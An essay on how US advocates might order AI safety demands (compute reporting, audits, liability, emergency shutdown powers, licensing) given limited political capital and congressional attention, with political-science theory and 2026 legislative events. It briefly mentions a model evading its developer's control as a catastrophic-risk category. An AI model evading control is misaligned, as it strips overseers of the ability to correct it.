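# How to rank AI safety demands when political capital and legislative attention are scarce

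## The choice, and the demands on the table

Ranking AI safety demands means deciding which laws to press for first when a campaign cannot win them all at once. People who want governments to make advanced AI safer can ask for reports on large training runs, outside tests of new models, rules on who pays when a model does harm, or a power to shut down dangerous models. Legislatures take up few subjects in any year, and each campaign uses up money, credibility and the patience of friendly lawmakers, leaving less for the next. Advocates and officials therefore end up with an order of priorities whether or not they write one down.

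The choice has become pressing in the United States. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control of the committees when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *AP Says Democrats Won Control of Both Chambers*, 2026). Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president, and in September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation. In a letter published on 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told the two contenders for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the winner should have a "day-one plan" for regulating AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen responded within days with a plan that includes compulsory independent evaluation of the leading companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, *Chris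 Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026).

Congress has several rival bills to consider. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. On 19 November a third bipartisan group released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which they are still drafting (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The Senate has been slower. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders in mid-September for a vote on their bill. Two weeks later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill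 before the election.

None of these is law, and no federal statute yet requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to guard against catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that the public could not otherwise get, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

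### The asks

An "ask" is a specific measure that campaigners want a government to adopt. *Our Priorities*, by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists 26 asks, including faster permits for data centers and a right for artists to keep their work out of training data. Those that concern catastrophic risk from frontier models fall into six families.

Five of the six demands can be ordered by how much of the decision about a model they take away from the developer. From least to most, the government's demands are "tell us", "let others check", "pay if harm follows", "stop when ordered" and "ask first".

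Compute reporting is a "tell us" demand. It requires developers to notify the government of any training run or model above a set amount of computation. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found in the state laws and in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Transparency duties add public documents. A company must publish a safety framework, which describes the dangers it watches for and how it will respond, and a report on each new model by the day of release. It must also notify officials of serious incidents. The earlier draft allowed 15 days for this, or 24 hours if someone might be about to die or suffer serious injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive the filings, and the US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per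 violation per day. These rules don't give officials the power to block a model's release.

"Let others check" covers evaluations and audits, which people often confuse. An evaluation examines the model, for example to test whether it can help somebody make a biological weapon. An audit examines whether the company follows its own safety plan and the law. The developer, a private firm or the state can run an evaluation, but an audit is of little use unless an outsider does it. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private body with standing access to unredacted records. The Commerce Department would license these verifiers, which is different from licensing models.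 In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI doubts that private verifiers can do the job at first, because no market for them exists yet, and wants the government to start the checking itself.

Liability applies only after harm occurs. Courts make a developer pay when its model injures people or destroys property, usually after a victim sues. Ordinary injury law already covers AI companies to some degree, so a campaign for liability mostly asks legislators to settle unclear points, such as who is liable for what an AI agent does on its own, or to refuse companies an immunity they want. Unlike liability payments, the fines above go to the state, and a company can owe one for a late report even if nobody was hurt.

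"Stop when ordered" relies on emergency authority, which lets an official suspend or restrict a model after finding that it poses an imminent and serious danger. The developer is free to proceed until an order comes, but must then comply at once and contest the order afterwards. In the FRONTIER Act the official is the secretary of commerce. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary makes a fresh finding, and the penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day. The Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Homeland Security Department. It would also require developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

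Licensing reverses that default. A developer may not train or release a model above some threshold until a regulator approves it, and the developer must show that the model is safe enough. OpenAI openly argued for licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement. The idea briefly returned in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, spoke of an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order the Trump administration issued in June was voluntary.

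Small changes can turn a mandatory test into a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires a government evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Giving the evaluators a veto, or removing the deadline, would be enough to make the test a licence. Two campaigns that both ask for "mandatory pre-release testing" may therefore want quite different laws.

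Funding for a public testing body is off the line because it puts no duty on any company. Congress must instead vote the money every year. The body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. ARI wants Congress to write CAISI into statute so that a later administration cannot simply close it. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the testing requirement in the framework it examined would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The value of several other demands depends on this funding.

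Some demands go further than licensing, which would allow AI development with permission. They would prohibit some development altogether, at least for a time. Hickenlooper's letter suggests that the Senate consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors without human direction. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

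In the state legislatures, the line has also roughly matched the order of political difficulty. Disclosure passed. New York and California dropped compulsory third-party evaluation from their bills before the final versions, though Illinois kept it. A duty to build in a full shutdown, one of the most disputed parts of the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, is missing from the newer bills that CSIS compared. But CSIS's analysis stops at June 2026, and shutdown proposals have since returned in Congress and in California. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, posted on 23 November, counted three live proposals that include emergency shutdowns, none of them enacted. A ranking based on what passed last year can therefore go out of date quickly.

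### What the law already requires

Many of the milder demands are already law somewhere. California enacted its frontier AI statute, SB 53, in September 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois with SB 315 in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, with Illinois also requiring an outside audit. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and CSIS judges that it covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The US federal arrangement is voluntary. The June order lets companies give the government access to a model before release, and CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The federal government also has blunter, compulsory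 powers, and on 12 June it used export controls to cut off people who are not US citizens from Mythos and a second model, Fable. But export law governs who may have a technology, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking how a developer handles catastrophic risk.

A federal law could weaken this baseline as well as add to it, because federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, while the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise a federal floor that would displace only weaker state rules. This difference can decide whether a bill is worth having. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of what it would do to state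 laws.

### From bill to law

When a member introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to the committees that cover its subjects. Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing, a round of amendments and a vote, and most bills never get them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July 2026 and is still pending there. It lapses when the present Congress ends in January. Its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it, and the committee chairs will be from the other party.

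A bill that gets out of committee needs floor time, which party leaders control, so Hawley and Blumenthal pressed theirs. The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it, so a contested bill needs 60 votes in practice. Hickenlooper's letter put the Democrats' best case at 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat held firm. Both chambers must then pass the same text and the president must sign it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all of them vote, eleven more than the Democrats' best case. For the next two years, then, any demand that requires an ordinary bill will need some Republican senators and, very probably, Trump's signature.

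### The question

Suppose a campaign has a fixed amount of legislative attention and political capital. Legislative attention is the time that committees, staff, party leaders and the floor can give to a bill. Political capital is the goodwill, credibility, allies and leverage that help an actor get a decision it could not otherwise get. Which demands should the campaign put first, and what would change that order?

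Putting a demand "first" can mean introducing it earliest, in January rather than in 2028, or giving it up last when a bill's sponsors start trading provisions. A group might start with CAISI's budget because few people will fight it, yet regard emergency authority as the one provision it would never trade away. Because real bills bundle several demands, the question of what to give up last comes up even when there is only one bill to support.

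People already rank these demands. On 16 September ARI (2026) and many other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders with what they called a minimum: binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. They said whistleblower protection and chatbot rules for children also deserved attention, but left them out of the minimum. Liability is not in that minimum but is in Van Hollen's plan, alongside data-center costs, export controls and an antitrust bill. Part of the difference must come from what each side thinks a measure would do, and part from what each thinks the Senate will accept. A list of priorities alone does not show which of these two separate judgments shaped it.

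Opposing bills that would weaken AI regulation takes the same political capital and legislative attention as pushing for new rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote added no new safety rules, but advocates could hardly have done without it. The FRONTIER Act revives preemption of state laws in a narrower form.

A serious incident could change the order by making an emergency power passable within weeks. A preemption clause could also change it by turning a reporting law from a gain into a loss. The order also depends heavily on whether a modest first law makes the next one easier to pass or leads Congress to think it has dealt with AI, which is harder to observe.

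## What political capital is, and whether it can be spent

A campaign that ranks its demands assumes that winning one uses up political capital it could have put towards another. Whether that is true depends on what political capital is. If it is whatever wins a decision that an actor could not otherwise get, we can test for it. For example, a campaign for compulsory audits has capital with a senator to the extent that its support makes her more likely to vote for an audit bill than she would be if it stayed silent. If she would have voted yes anyway, the campaign has not used any capital or shown that it has any.

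The test is hard to apply, because nobody observes the vote she would otherwise have cast, and people who trade on influence take credit for whatever happens. Fairshake is the crypto industry's network of super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. After the 2026 midterms its spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidates were the favourites and in 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Only the competitive races are much evidence of the network's influence, and its record in them was close to what chance would produce.

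### Five parts that behave differently

Money is the part of political capital that can literally be spent. A dollar that buys an advertisement is gone, and an election fund loses much of its use on election day, though leftover money carries over to the next cycle. Donors can add more at any time. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, predicts a very large influx soon, as employees of the leading AI companies put part of their stock-market windfalls into politics.

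Goodwill exists between particular people. A lawmaker who takes a hard vote at a campaign's request will want something back, perhaps public thanks at home or silence over the next disagreement, and will be slower to do it again a month later. So a request uses up goodwill roughly in proportion to how hard it is for the lawmaker to grant. Small favours can build goodwill, since they give two offices a reason to work together. Unused goodwill also decays, because members retire and lose their seats. A group that spent 2026 courting Republican committee chairs will find Democrats in those chairs in January. A campaign can also lose goodwill quickly, as ARI may have done with Representative Trahan by running advertisements against her.

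Credibility is other people's belief that a campaign's factual claims are right and that its promises and threats are real. Asking for things does not use it up, but mistakes and empty threats do, which is why some advocates worry about warning too early. Credibility grows when someone checks a claim and finds it correct, and it can fade when a campaign stays silent. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht warned the big AI developers that they risked their standing as trusted advisers by staying out of the debate over state laws, because congressional offices were putting more weight on who turned up.

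Coalition strength is the number and variety of groups that will act together. Fighting together usually increases it, but only for goals the members share. The alliance that beat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws included labor unions, child-safety groups and right-wing populists. Leicht thinks most of them would never accept a deal that gave up state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier models. If he is right, the alliance is much stronger at stopping bills than at bargaining over them, and a campaign that asks it to bargain will lose some of its members.

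No group owns public concern, and appealing to it does not use it up, but it shifts with events and may attach to the wrong subject. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a March NBC News poll in which 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. It also cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although AI had risen faster than any other issue. Much of the feeling that did affect voting was about data centers, an issue that Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits with helping Democrats in key races. A lawmaker can satisfy a voter who is angry about a data center without doing anything about frontier models. Leicht expects safety advocates to lose influence within their own coalition as AI becomes more prominent, because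 popular measures against AI far outnumber the few that matter for catastrophic risk.

Only money and goodwill, then, run down with use, much as a bank balance does. An ask that relies mainly on credibility, such as a request for better government testing backed by sound technical evidence, may not reduce a campaign's political capital. An ask that requires a wavering Republican senator to defy the president uses up goodwill that the campaign cannot easily replace before the next vote.

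### The stock view and its critics

Political scientists developed most of the theory by studying presidents, who have far more leverage than any advocacy group. Richard Neustadt's *Presidential Power* (1960) starts from the observation that presidents can seldom simply command. Greenstein lists the three resources Neustadt thought they had instead: the formal powers of the office, a reputation among Washington professionals for skill and determination, and prestige with the public, which matters chiefly because other politicians notice it.

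A president's reputation influences Congress because some members will go along without being pressed if they expect the president to win or to punish opponents. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Neustadt*, a single failure does little damage, but people learn from a pattern of failures that resistance is safe. Neustadt therefore told presidents to weigh each decision partly by its effect on their future influence. An advocacy group has no formal powers to bargain with, but its reputation matters in the same way. If it regularly promises to defend its friends in Congress and then does not, members will trust its promises less.

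In *The President's Agenda* (1982), which rests on interviews with White House staff, Paul Light traced a president's capital mainly to the party's seats in Congress, public approval and the margin of victory. All of these tend to be highest at the start and to shrink afterwards, while the president's staff get better at their jobs. Light called these trends the cycle of decreasing influence and the cycle of increasing effectiveness. An administration that waits until it knows how to pass a difficult bill will therefore have fewer votes to pass it with. Lyndon Johnson made a similar point more bluntly. In a Brookings event transcript (2016), William Antholis recalls Johnson's remark that a president gets one year before members of Congress start thinking about their own re-election.

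George Edwards of Texas A&M University, the best-known sceptic, writes in *The Potential for Presidential Leadership* (2020) that no systematic study has shown that presidents can reliably persuade others to support them. By the time a president lobbies for a bill, most members have made up their minds based on party, ideology, earlier commitments and what their constituents want, so persuasion works only on the few who remain. Presidents who seemed to master Congress had majorities that already agreed with them. Franklin Roosevelt's banking bill cleared the House in 1933 after 38 minutes of debate. Johnson passed a great deal in 1965 and 1966 with large liberal majorities. After his party lost 47 House seats and four Senate seats, he found legislating much harder, although he knew Congress as well as ever.

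Edwards nevertheless uses the term himself. He recounts that Ronald Reagan's aides met within a week of the 1981 assassination attempt to decide how to use the political capital it had created. He also credits Reagan's team with knowing that they lacked the capital for a broad programme, so they concentrated on the budget and defence and left divisive social issues alone. Edwards denies that a leader can create capital by persuasion, but he accepts that favourable conditions exist and run out. Like Light, he thinks it wise to choose a few priorities while they last.

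Neustadt and Edwards disagree about what to do when conditions are poor. Neustadt thinks a patient actor can build up a reputation. Edwards thinks the attempt often backfires, because a loud public campaign brings out well-funded opponents and opinion usually moves away from the president's position. His warning probably applies more strongly to advocates than to presidents, because advocates have fewer ways to reward the people they have put at political risk.

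In 2013 the journalist Michael Hirsh denied that political capital exists. In the passages that Political Wire's *There's No Such Thing as Political Capital* (2013) reproduces, he calls it a "pseudo-concept" and argues that nobody knows what is possible until they try. He quotes the congressional scholar Norman Ornstein: "Winning wins." As evidence, Hirsh pointed to two issues that had suddenly reached the political agenda: gun control, after the school shooting at Newtown, and immigration reform, after the 2012 election showed Republicans how badly they were doing with Hispanic voters. He was right that neither opening came from political capital President Obama had saved up. But in April 2013 the main gun proposal, on background checks, got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. The immigration bill passed the Senate in June but never got a vote in the House.

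It is hard to test whether early legislative wins lead to later ones, because the same large majorities deliver both. First Year 2017, a project on presidents' first years, warned the incoming president in a letter that political capital is limited, but added that success "will build on itself". Electoral success, at least, does not reliably lead to legislative success. Fortier and Ornstein (2007), in *Introduction*, describe George W. Bush after his re-election as having plenty of political capital and being ready to use it on Social Security and the tax code. His Social Security plan never reached a floor vote in either chamber.

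### Health care before climate

The Obama administration's first two years are a good test of these theories because Obama had promised two large reforms, extending health insurance and limiting greenhouse gases, and his administration gave health care priority. Democrats held the House comfortably, and for parts of 2009 they and their allies had 60 seats in the Senate.

The House passed its climate bill first, approving the American Clean Energy and Security Act on 26 June 2009 by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The bill set a falling national limit on emissions and let companies trade permits under it, a system known as cap and trade. By 2020 emissions were to be 17 percent below their 2005 level.

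The Senate spent most of the rest of the year on health care and passed its bill on Christmas Eve. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts, and the Democrats lost their sixtieth seat. They saved health care by having the House pass the Senate's bill in March, by the same 219 to 212. They couldn't do this for climate because the Senate hadn't passed a climate bill. John Kerry, Joseph Lieberman and the Republican Lindsey Graham were still negotiating one when Graham walked out in April, complaining that Democratic leaders might take up immigration first. In July the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the climate bill without a floor vote.

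One explanation, which follows from Light's account, is that the White House had limited influence, used it on health care, and had too little left for climate. The timing fits, since the 60 votes existed for only a few months and health care took up that time. House Democratic leaders had also used up goodwill when members from coal and manufacturing districts took a politically dangerous vote for a bill that died.

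However, a general shortage of political capital does not fit the events of July 2010. On 21 July, the day before Reid abandoned the climate bill, Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act, the largest overhaul of financial regulation since the 1930s. The Senate had passed it six days earlier with three Republican votes. Evidently the Democrats could still pass a large, contested bill after health care, but not the climate bill. Edwards's approach explains the difference more easily. In a deep recession, several Democratic senators from states that mined coal or burned a lot of it did not want to raise energy prices, and almost no Republicans would replace their votes.

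In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol put the blame elsewhere, comparing the campaigns for health reform and the climate bill. Health reformers had built a coalition, Health Care for America Now, with organisers in many states who could press wavering members for months. Climate advocates relied on advertising to create a favourable mood and on an alliance of large environmental groups and corporations that negotiated the bill's terms in Washington. Meanwhile, Republican voters had been turning against climate action since about 2007, and the Tea Party movement made their senators fear a primary challenge more than they valued a deal with business. Skocpol did not think a bigger effort by Obama would have saved the bill. Joseph Romm, a climate writer, replied that she had let the president off too lightly.

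Skocpol's comparison is the most useful of these accounts for a campaign choosing its asks, because it separates kinds of capital. The climate groups had money and good access to congressional leaders, but these could not make up for their lack of a coalition with influence in the states. The comparison rests on only two campaigns, though, and they differed in many other ways, including how visible the benefits were to ordinary voters. Edwards notes that health reform lacked majority support even six years after it passed, and that the campaign for it provoked expensive opposition from business and insurers.

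The climate bill probably would not have passed even if it had gone first. It would have had more Senate time and a sixtieth Democrat, but it would still have faced the reluctant coal-state senators. The order did matter for health care, which very likely would have failed if it had reached the Senate floor a few months later. The case gives little support to the claim that one legislative win leads to others. It better supports the view that a narrow majority should start with whichever large bill it can pass.

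### What money buys in Washington

Money is the easiest part of political capital to count, so researchers have been able to test its effect on more than a handful of cases. The most careful attempt is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech. They asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists which issues they had recently worked on, which gave them 98 issues from the last years of the Clinton administration and the first of George W. Bush's. For each issue, they identified the competing sides, interviewed their leading members, recorded resources such as staff, budgets and campaign contributions, and then followed the issue for four years.

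On about 60 percent of the issues, policy had not changed by the end. When it did change, the change was more often substantial than marginal. The side with more resources did not win much more often, partly because rich companies and poor citizens' groups were often on the same side. Baumgartner and his co-authors also argued that existing policy already reflects earlier struggles, so the rich have usually won a good deal before a study begins.

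Spending could matter even if it correlates only weakly with outcomes. If each side raises money until it roughly matches the other, spending will appear to make no difference, yet a side that stopped spending could lose badly. We can't tell from the study whether this is happening or money really has little effect. Its finding about inertia is more solid, and it implies that some AI safety demands are easier to win than others. Most require a new federal law, so they start out more likely to fail than to pass. But when advocates defend state AI laws against preemption, they are protecting the status quo, so the same money and goodwill should achieve more.

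### Rival AI money in New York

The Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is an example of matched spending. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future, a super PAC network whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, chose him as its first target. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reports that this prompted groups linked to Anthropic to respond. The main one was Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

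*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on this race, out of $50.7 million across all primaries. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* splits this into about $13 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Rogelberg's total is higher, at $27 million, because she counts the $19 million that all the groups supporting AI safety spent for Bores, not just the spending by Public First, the largest of them.

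On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who had the retiring congressman's endorsement and $10 million in support from a group backed by Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had himself co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". So whichever man won, the seat was going to a supporter of regulation, the issue that had drawn the money.

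Neither network can show that it changed the result. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is a partisan in this fight, and Public First's millions would also have helped Bores. But the $8 million attack certainly made an obscure state legislator famous.

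Leicht concludes from the race that when money for a cause runs through one or two visible networks, opponents can identify it, raise funds against it and oppose it wherever it is spent. A smaller sum can spoil its effect if it attracts enough attention. The race then becomes a contest about AI money, and other politicians conclude that AI is a politically dangerous subject. Leicht reports that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI. He recommends many separate organisations, with different politics and donors, that can each speak to candidates the present safety groups cannot reach.

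The New York race supports the counter-spending part of this argument. It is weaker evidence on whether smaller sums can spoil larger ones, because Lasher was the favourite from the start and had Bloomberg's help. Whether scattered money would have met less resistance is untested. The networks themselves seem to have reached part of Leicht's conclusion. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Even then, their largest general election bet lost (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

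Leicht himself sets out a serious case for the other side. On this view, Democrats will drive technology regulation, and no Democrat can build a majority against labor, child-safety groups and public opinion, so donors should back the one coalition that can win instead of scattering their money. Deterrence is another reason to concentrate money. Political operatives told Leicht that leaving Bores undefended would have let Leading the Future gain a reputation for ending its opponents' careers. Fairshake had that reputation after 2024, when it claimed credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and in 2025 Congress passed the crypto industry's bill on dollar-backed tokens. White thinks much of the industry's leverage came from lawmakers' fear. Such a reputation is a form of what Neustadt called professional reputation, and only a large, concentrated fund can buy it.

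Political capital that rests on fear can also be lost in a single election. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won. A political fund that relies on legislators' fear has to keep winning public contests, and its opponents have the most reason to spend money on those contests.

Safety groups have more reason to concentrate their demands than their money. A senator who takes a risk for a bill needs to know which groups will defend her afterwards, and she cannot find out if five safety organisations want five different things. Leicht opposes concentrating even the demands. He would rather see safety groups fight each other in Congress than unite behind an agenda that none of them has good grounds to be sure of, and the evidence for any one agenda is thin. Still, the organisations that wrote to Senate leaders in September signed one short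 list of demands despite having separate budgets, donors and politics.

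## Legislative attention and the routes around it

A short joint list of demands helps only if Congress takes it up, and Congress takes up very little of what its members propose. The House numbers bills in the order members introduce them, and on 20 November Trump signed H.R. 10159 (The White House, *Congressional Bills H.R. 5284, H.R. 8352*, 2026), so House members alone have introduced more than 10,000 bills since January 2025. In the previous Congress, members of both chambers introduced more than 16,000 bills, and 274 became law. Many of the bills that pass are small. One that Trump signed on 20 November changes some of the terms used for Social Security benefits, and another is a land transfer for a single Native American tribe (The White House, *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834*, 2026).

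### Why attention is scarcer than agreement

Most of the other bills died without anyone voting against them. Members of Congress agree on far more than they have time to pass, and even a bill with majority support can fail when something more urgent arrives. In the summer of 2001 the Senate and then the House passed versions of a Patients' Bill of Rights, which would have given people new protections against their health insurers. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress turned to security, and the chambers never agreed on a final bill. They still disagreed about patients' right to sue, so the bill might have failed anyway, but after September nobody with the power to resolve that disagreement was working on it.

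Frank Baumgartner, who led the lobbying study of 98 issues, and his fellow political scientist Bryan Jones built a theory of government on this kind of scarcity in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). The theory starts from the fact that a person can think hard about only one thing at a time. Organisations partly escape this limit by dividing up the work. Congressional committees handle hundreds of subjects in parallel, usually making small adjustments with the same agencies and interest groups. A large change needs the president, the party leaders and the floor, which take up big subjects more or less one at a time. A subject can therefore stay with its specialists for decades and then move up to the leaders for a few months, when a great deal can change. Jones and Baumgartner call this pattern of long stability and short bursts "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from evolutionary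 biology.

Jones and Baumgartner's best evidence comes from federal budgets. They calculated the yearly change in each category of spending from 1947. If officials responded in proportion to a steady stream of varied news, these changes would roughly form a bell curve. The actual changes included far more tiny ones, fewer moderate ones and more enormous ones than a bell curve would. They attribute this to friction, meaning that rules and habits hold a policy in place while pressure builds, and when the policy finally changes, officials overcorrect. In related work, Jones and other colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in committee hearings than in statutes and budgets, which need more people's consent. An AI campaign should expect the same gap between getting a hearing and getting a law.

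The theory doesn't predict when the next burst will come, and wars and recessions account for some of the largest budget changes. It still gives a reason not to judge a campaign by its recent rate of progress, because several years without a federal AI law could precede either a burst or several more years without one.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first stage, only experts care about the problem. In the second, some event alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving it. In the third, people realise how much they would have to give up to solve it, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause it. In the fourth, some lose heart, others get bored, and interest falls. In the fifth, the problem gets only occasional attention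 for a long time. Downs thought problems were most likely to go through this cycle if they hurt a minority, arose from arrangements that benefit many people, and stopped being exciting.

Catastrophic risk from AI fits the first two conditions fairly well. It has hurt few people so far, and the industry that creates it serves over a billion. It doesn't yet fit the third, because new models keep making news. Downs also observed that agencies and programmes set up during the enthusiastic stage usually outlast it. The US Environmental Protection Agency opened in 1970, near the peak of public concern about pollution, and went on regulating after the concern subsided. If public attention to AI is going to fade, a campaign should use it to push for measures that will last afterwards.

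It is hard to say how much attention voters are paying to AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite midterm exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That seems to conflict with the Blue Rose survey, which ranked AI 29th of 39 issues. But people are more likely to say an issue matters when a poll asks about it alone, and the exit poll question combined AI with data centers. A ranking makes issues compete, as they do for time on the Senate's calendar, so the Blue Rose survey is probably the better guide to what a majority leader will feel pressed to schedule.

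### Where an AI bill can stall

The Senate normally sends a bill to the one committee that covers its main subject, while the House often sends a bill to several. AI safety demands fall under many committees. Senate Commerce oversees CAISI and its parent agency, Judiciary covers liability, Homeland Security covers the department that the Kill Switch Act would empower, and Banking covers export controls. Sponsors have some choice because a bill's wording affects where it goes, so a campaign can draft a demand to steer it toward a friendly chair. A bill that combines all the demands lets more chairs claim jurisdiction over it. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, draws a similar lesson from the failure of federal privacy legislation. It notes that lawmakers in both parties wanted a privacy law but disagreed about liability and state preemption,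 and predicts that an AI bill covering everything from copyright to elections would be too broad to pass.

Floor time is the next constraint, and a bill with overwhelming support can still fail there. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders never put it to a vote. In September 2026 the Senate Republicans' whip, John Barrasso, told Roll Call that he didn't see an AI proposal ready for a vote, citing the short work period and other priorities. The Republican leader, John Thune, who controlled the Senate floor, had been working on an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that built on one they had got through committee in the previous Congress. Even he could not say whether it would get any traction.

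Thune's difficulty suggests that AI legislation lacked agreement as well as attention. He had as much power over the schedule as anyone in Washington, but he lacked a text that enough senators supported. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the open question was whether the two parties could agree. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described senators as divided over how far to go on what was then the likeliest AI bill of the year, and *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement on what action to take. For frontier AI in 2026, agreement was at least as scarce as attention. The two shortages worsen each other, because senators settle differences by bargaining, which takes their time and their staff's. Several Republican senators said they didn't discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch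 on 15 September, when public alarm about AI was at its height.

The Senate's 60-vote rule takes floor time as well as votes. To end debate, senators file a motion and wait two days to vote on it. If 60 agree, opponents can still insist on up to 30 more hours. They can do this on both the motion to take up the bill and the bill itself, so a contested bill can occupy the floor for well over a week even when it has the votes. Leaders rarely spend that long on a bill that might lose. The Irish Times' *Chuck Schumer defeats Chris Van Hollen to keep US Senate Democratic leadership* (2026) confirms that Democrats won the 56 seats Hickenlooper had hoped for, so they start four votes short of 60. If nobody opposes a bill, the Senate can pass it in minutes by unanimous consent, but any one senator can block this by objecting.

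Budget bills are an exception because the Senate can pass them with a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. Opponents can strike out provisions that have only an incidental effect on federal money, so a campaign could use reconciliation to fund CAISI but not to require audits of models.

### The quarrel over a select committee

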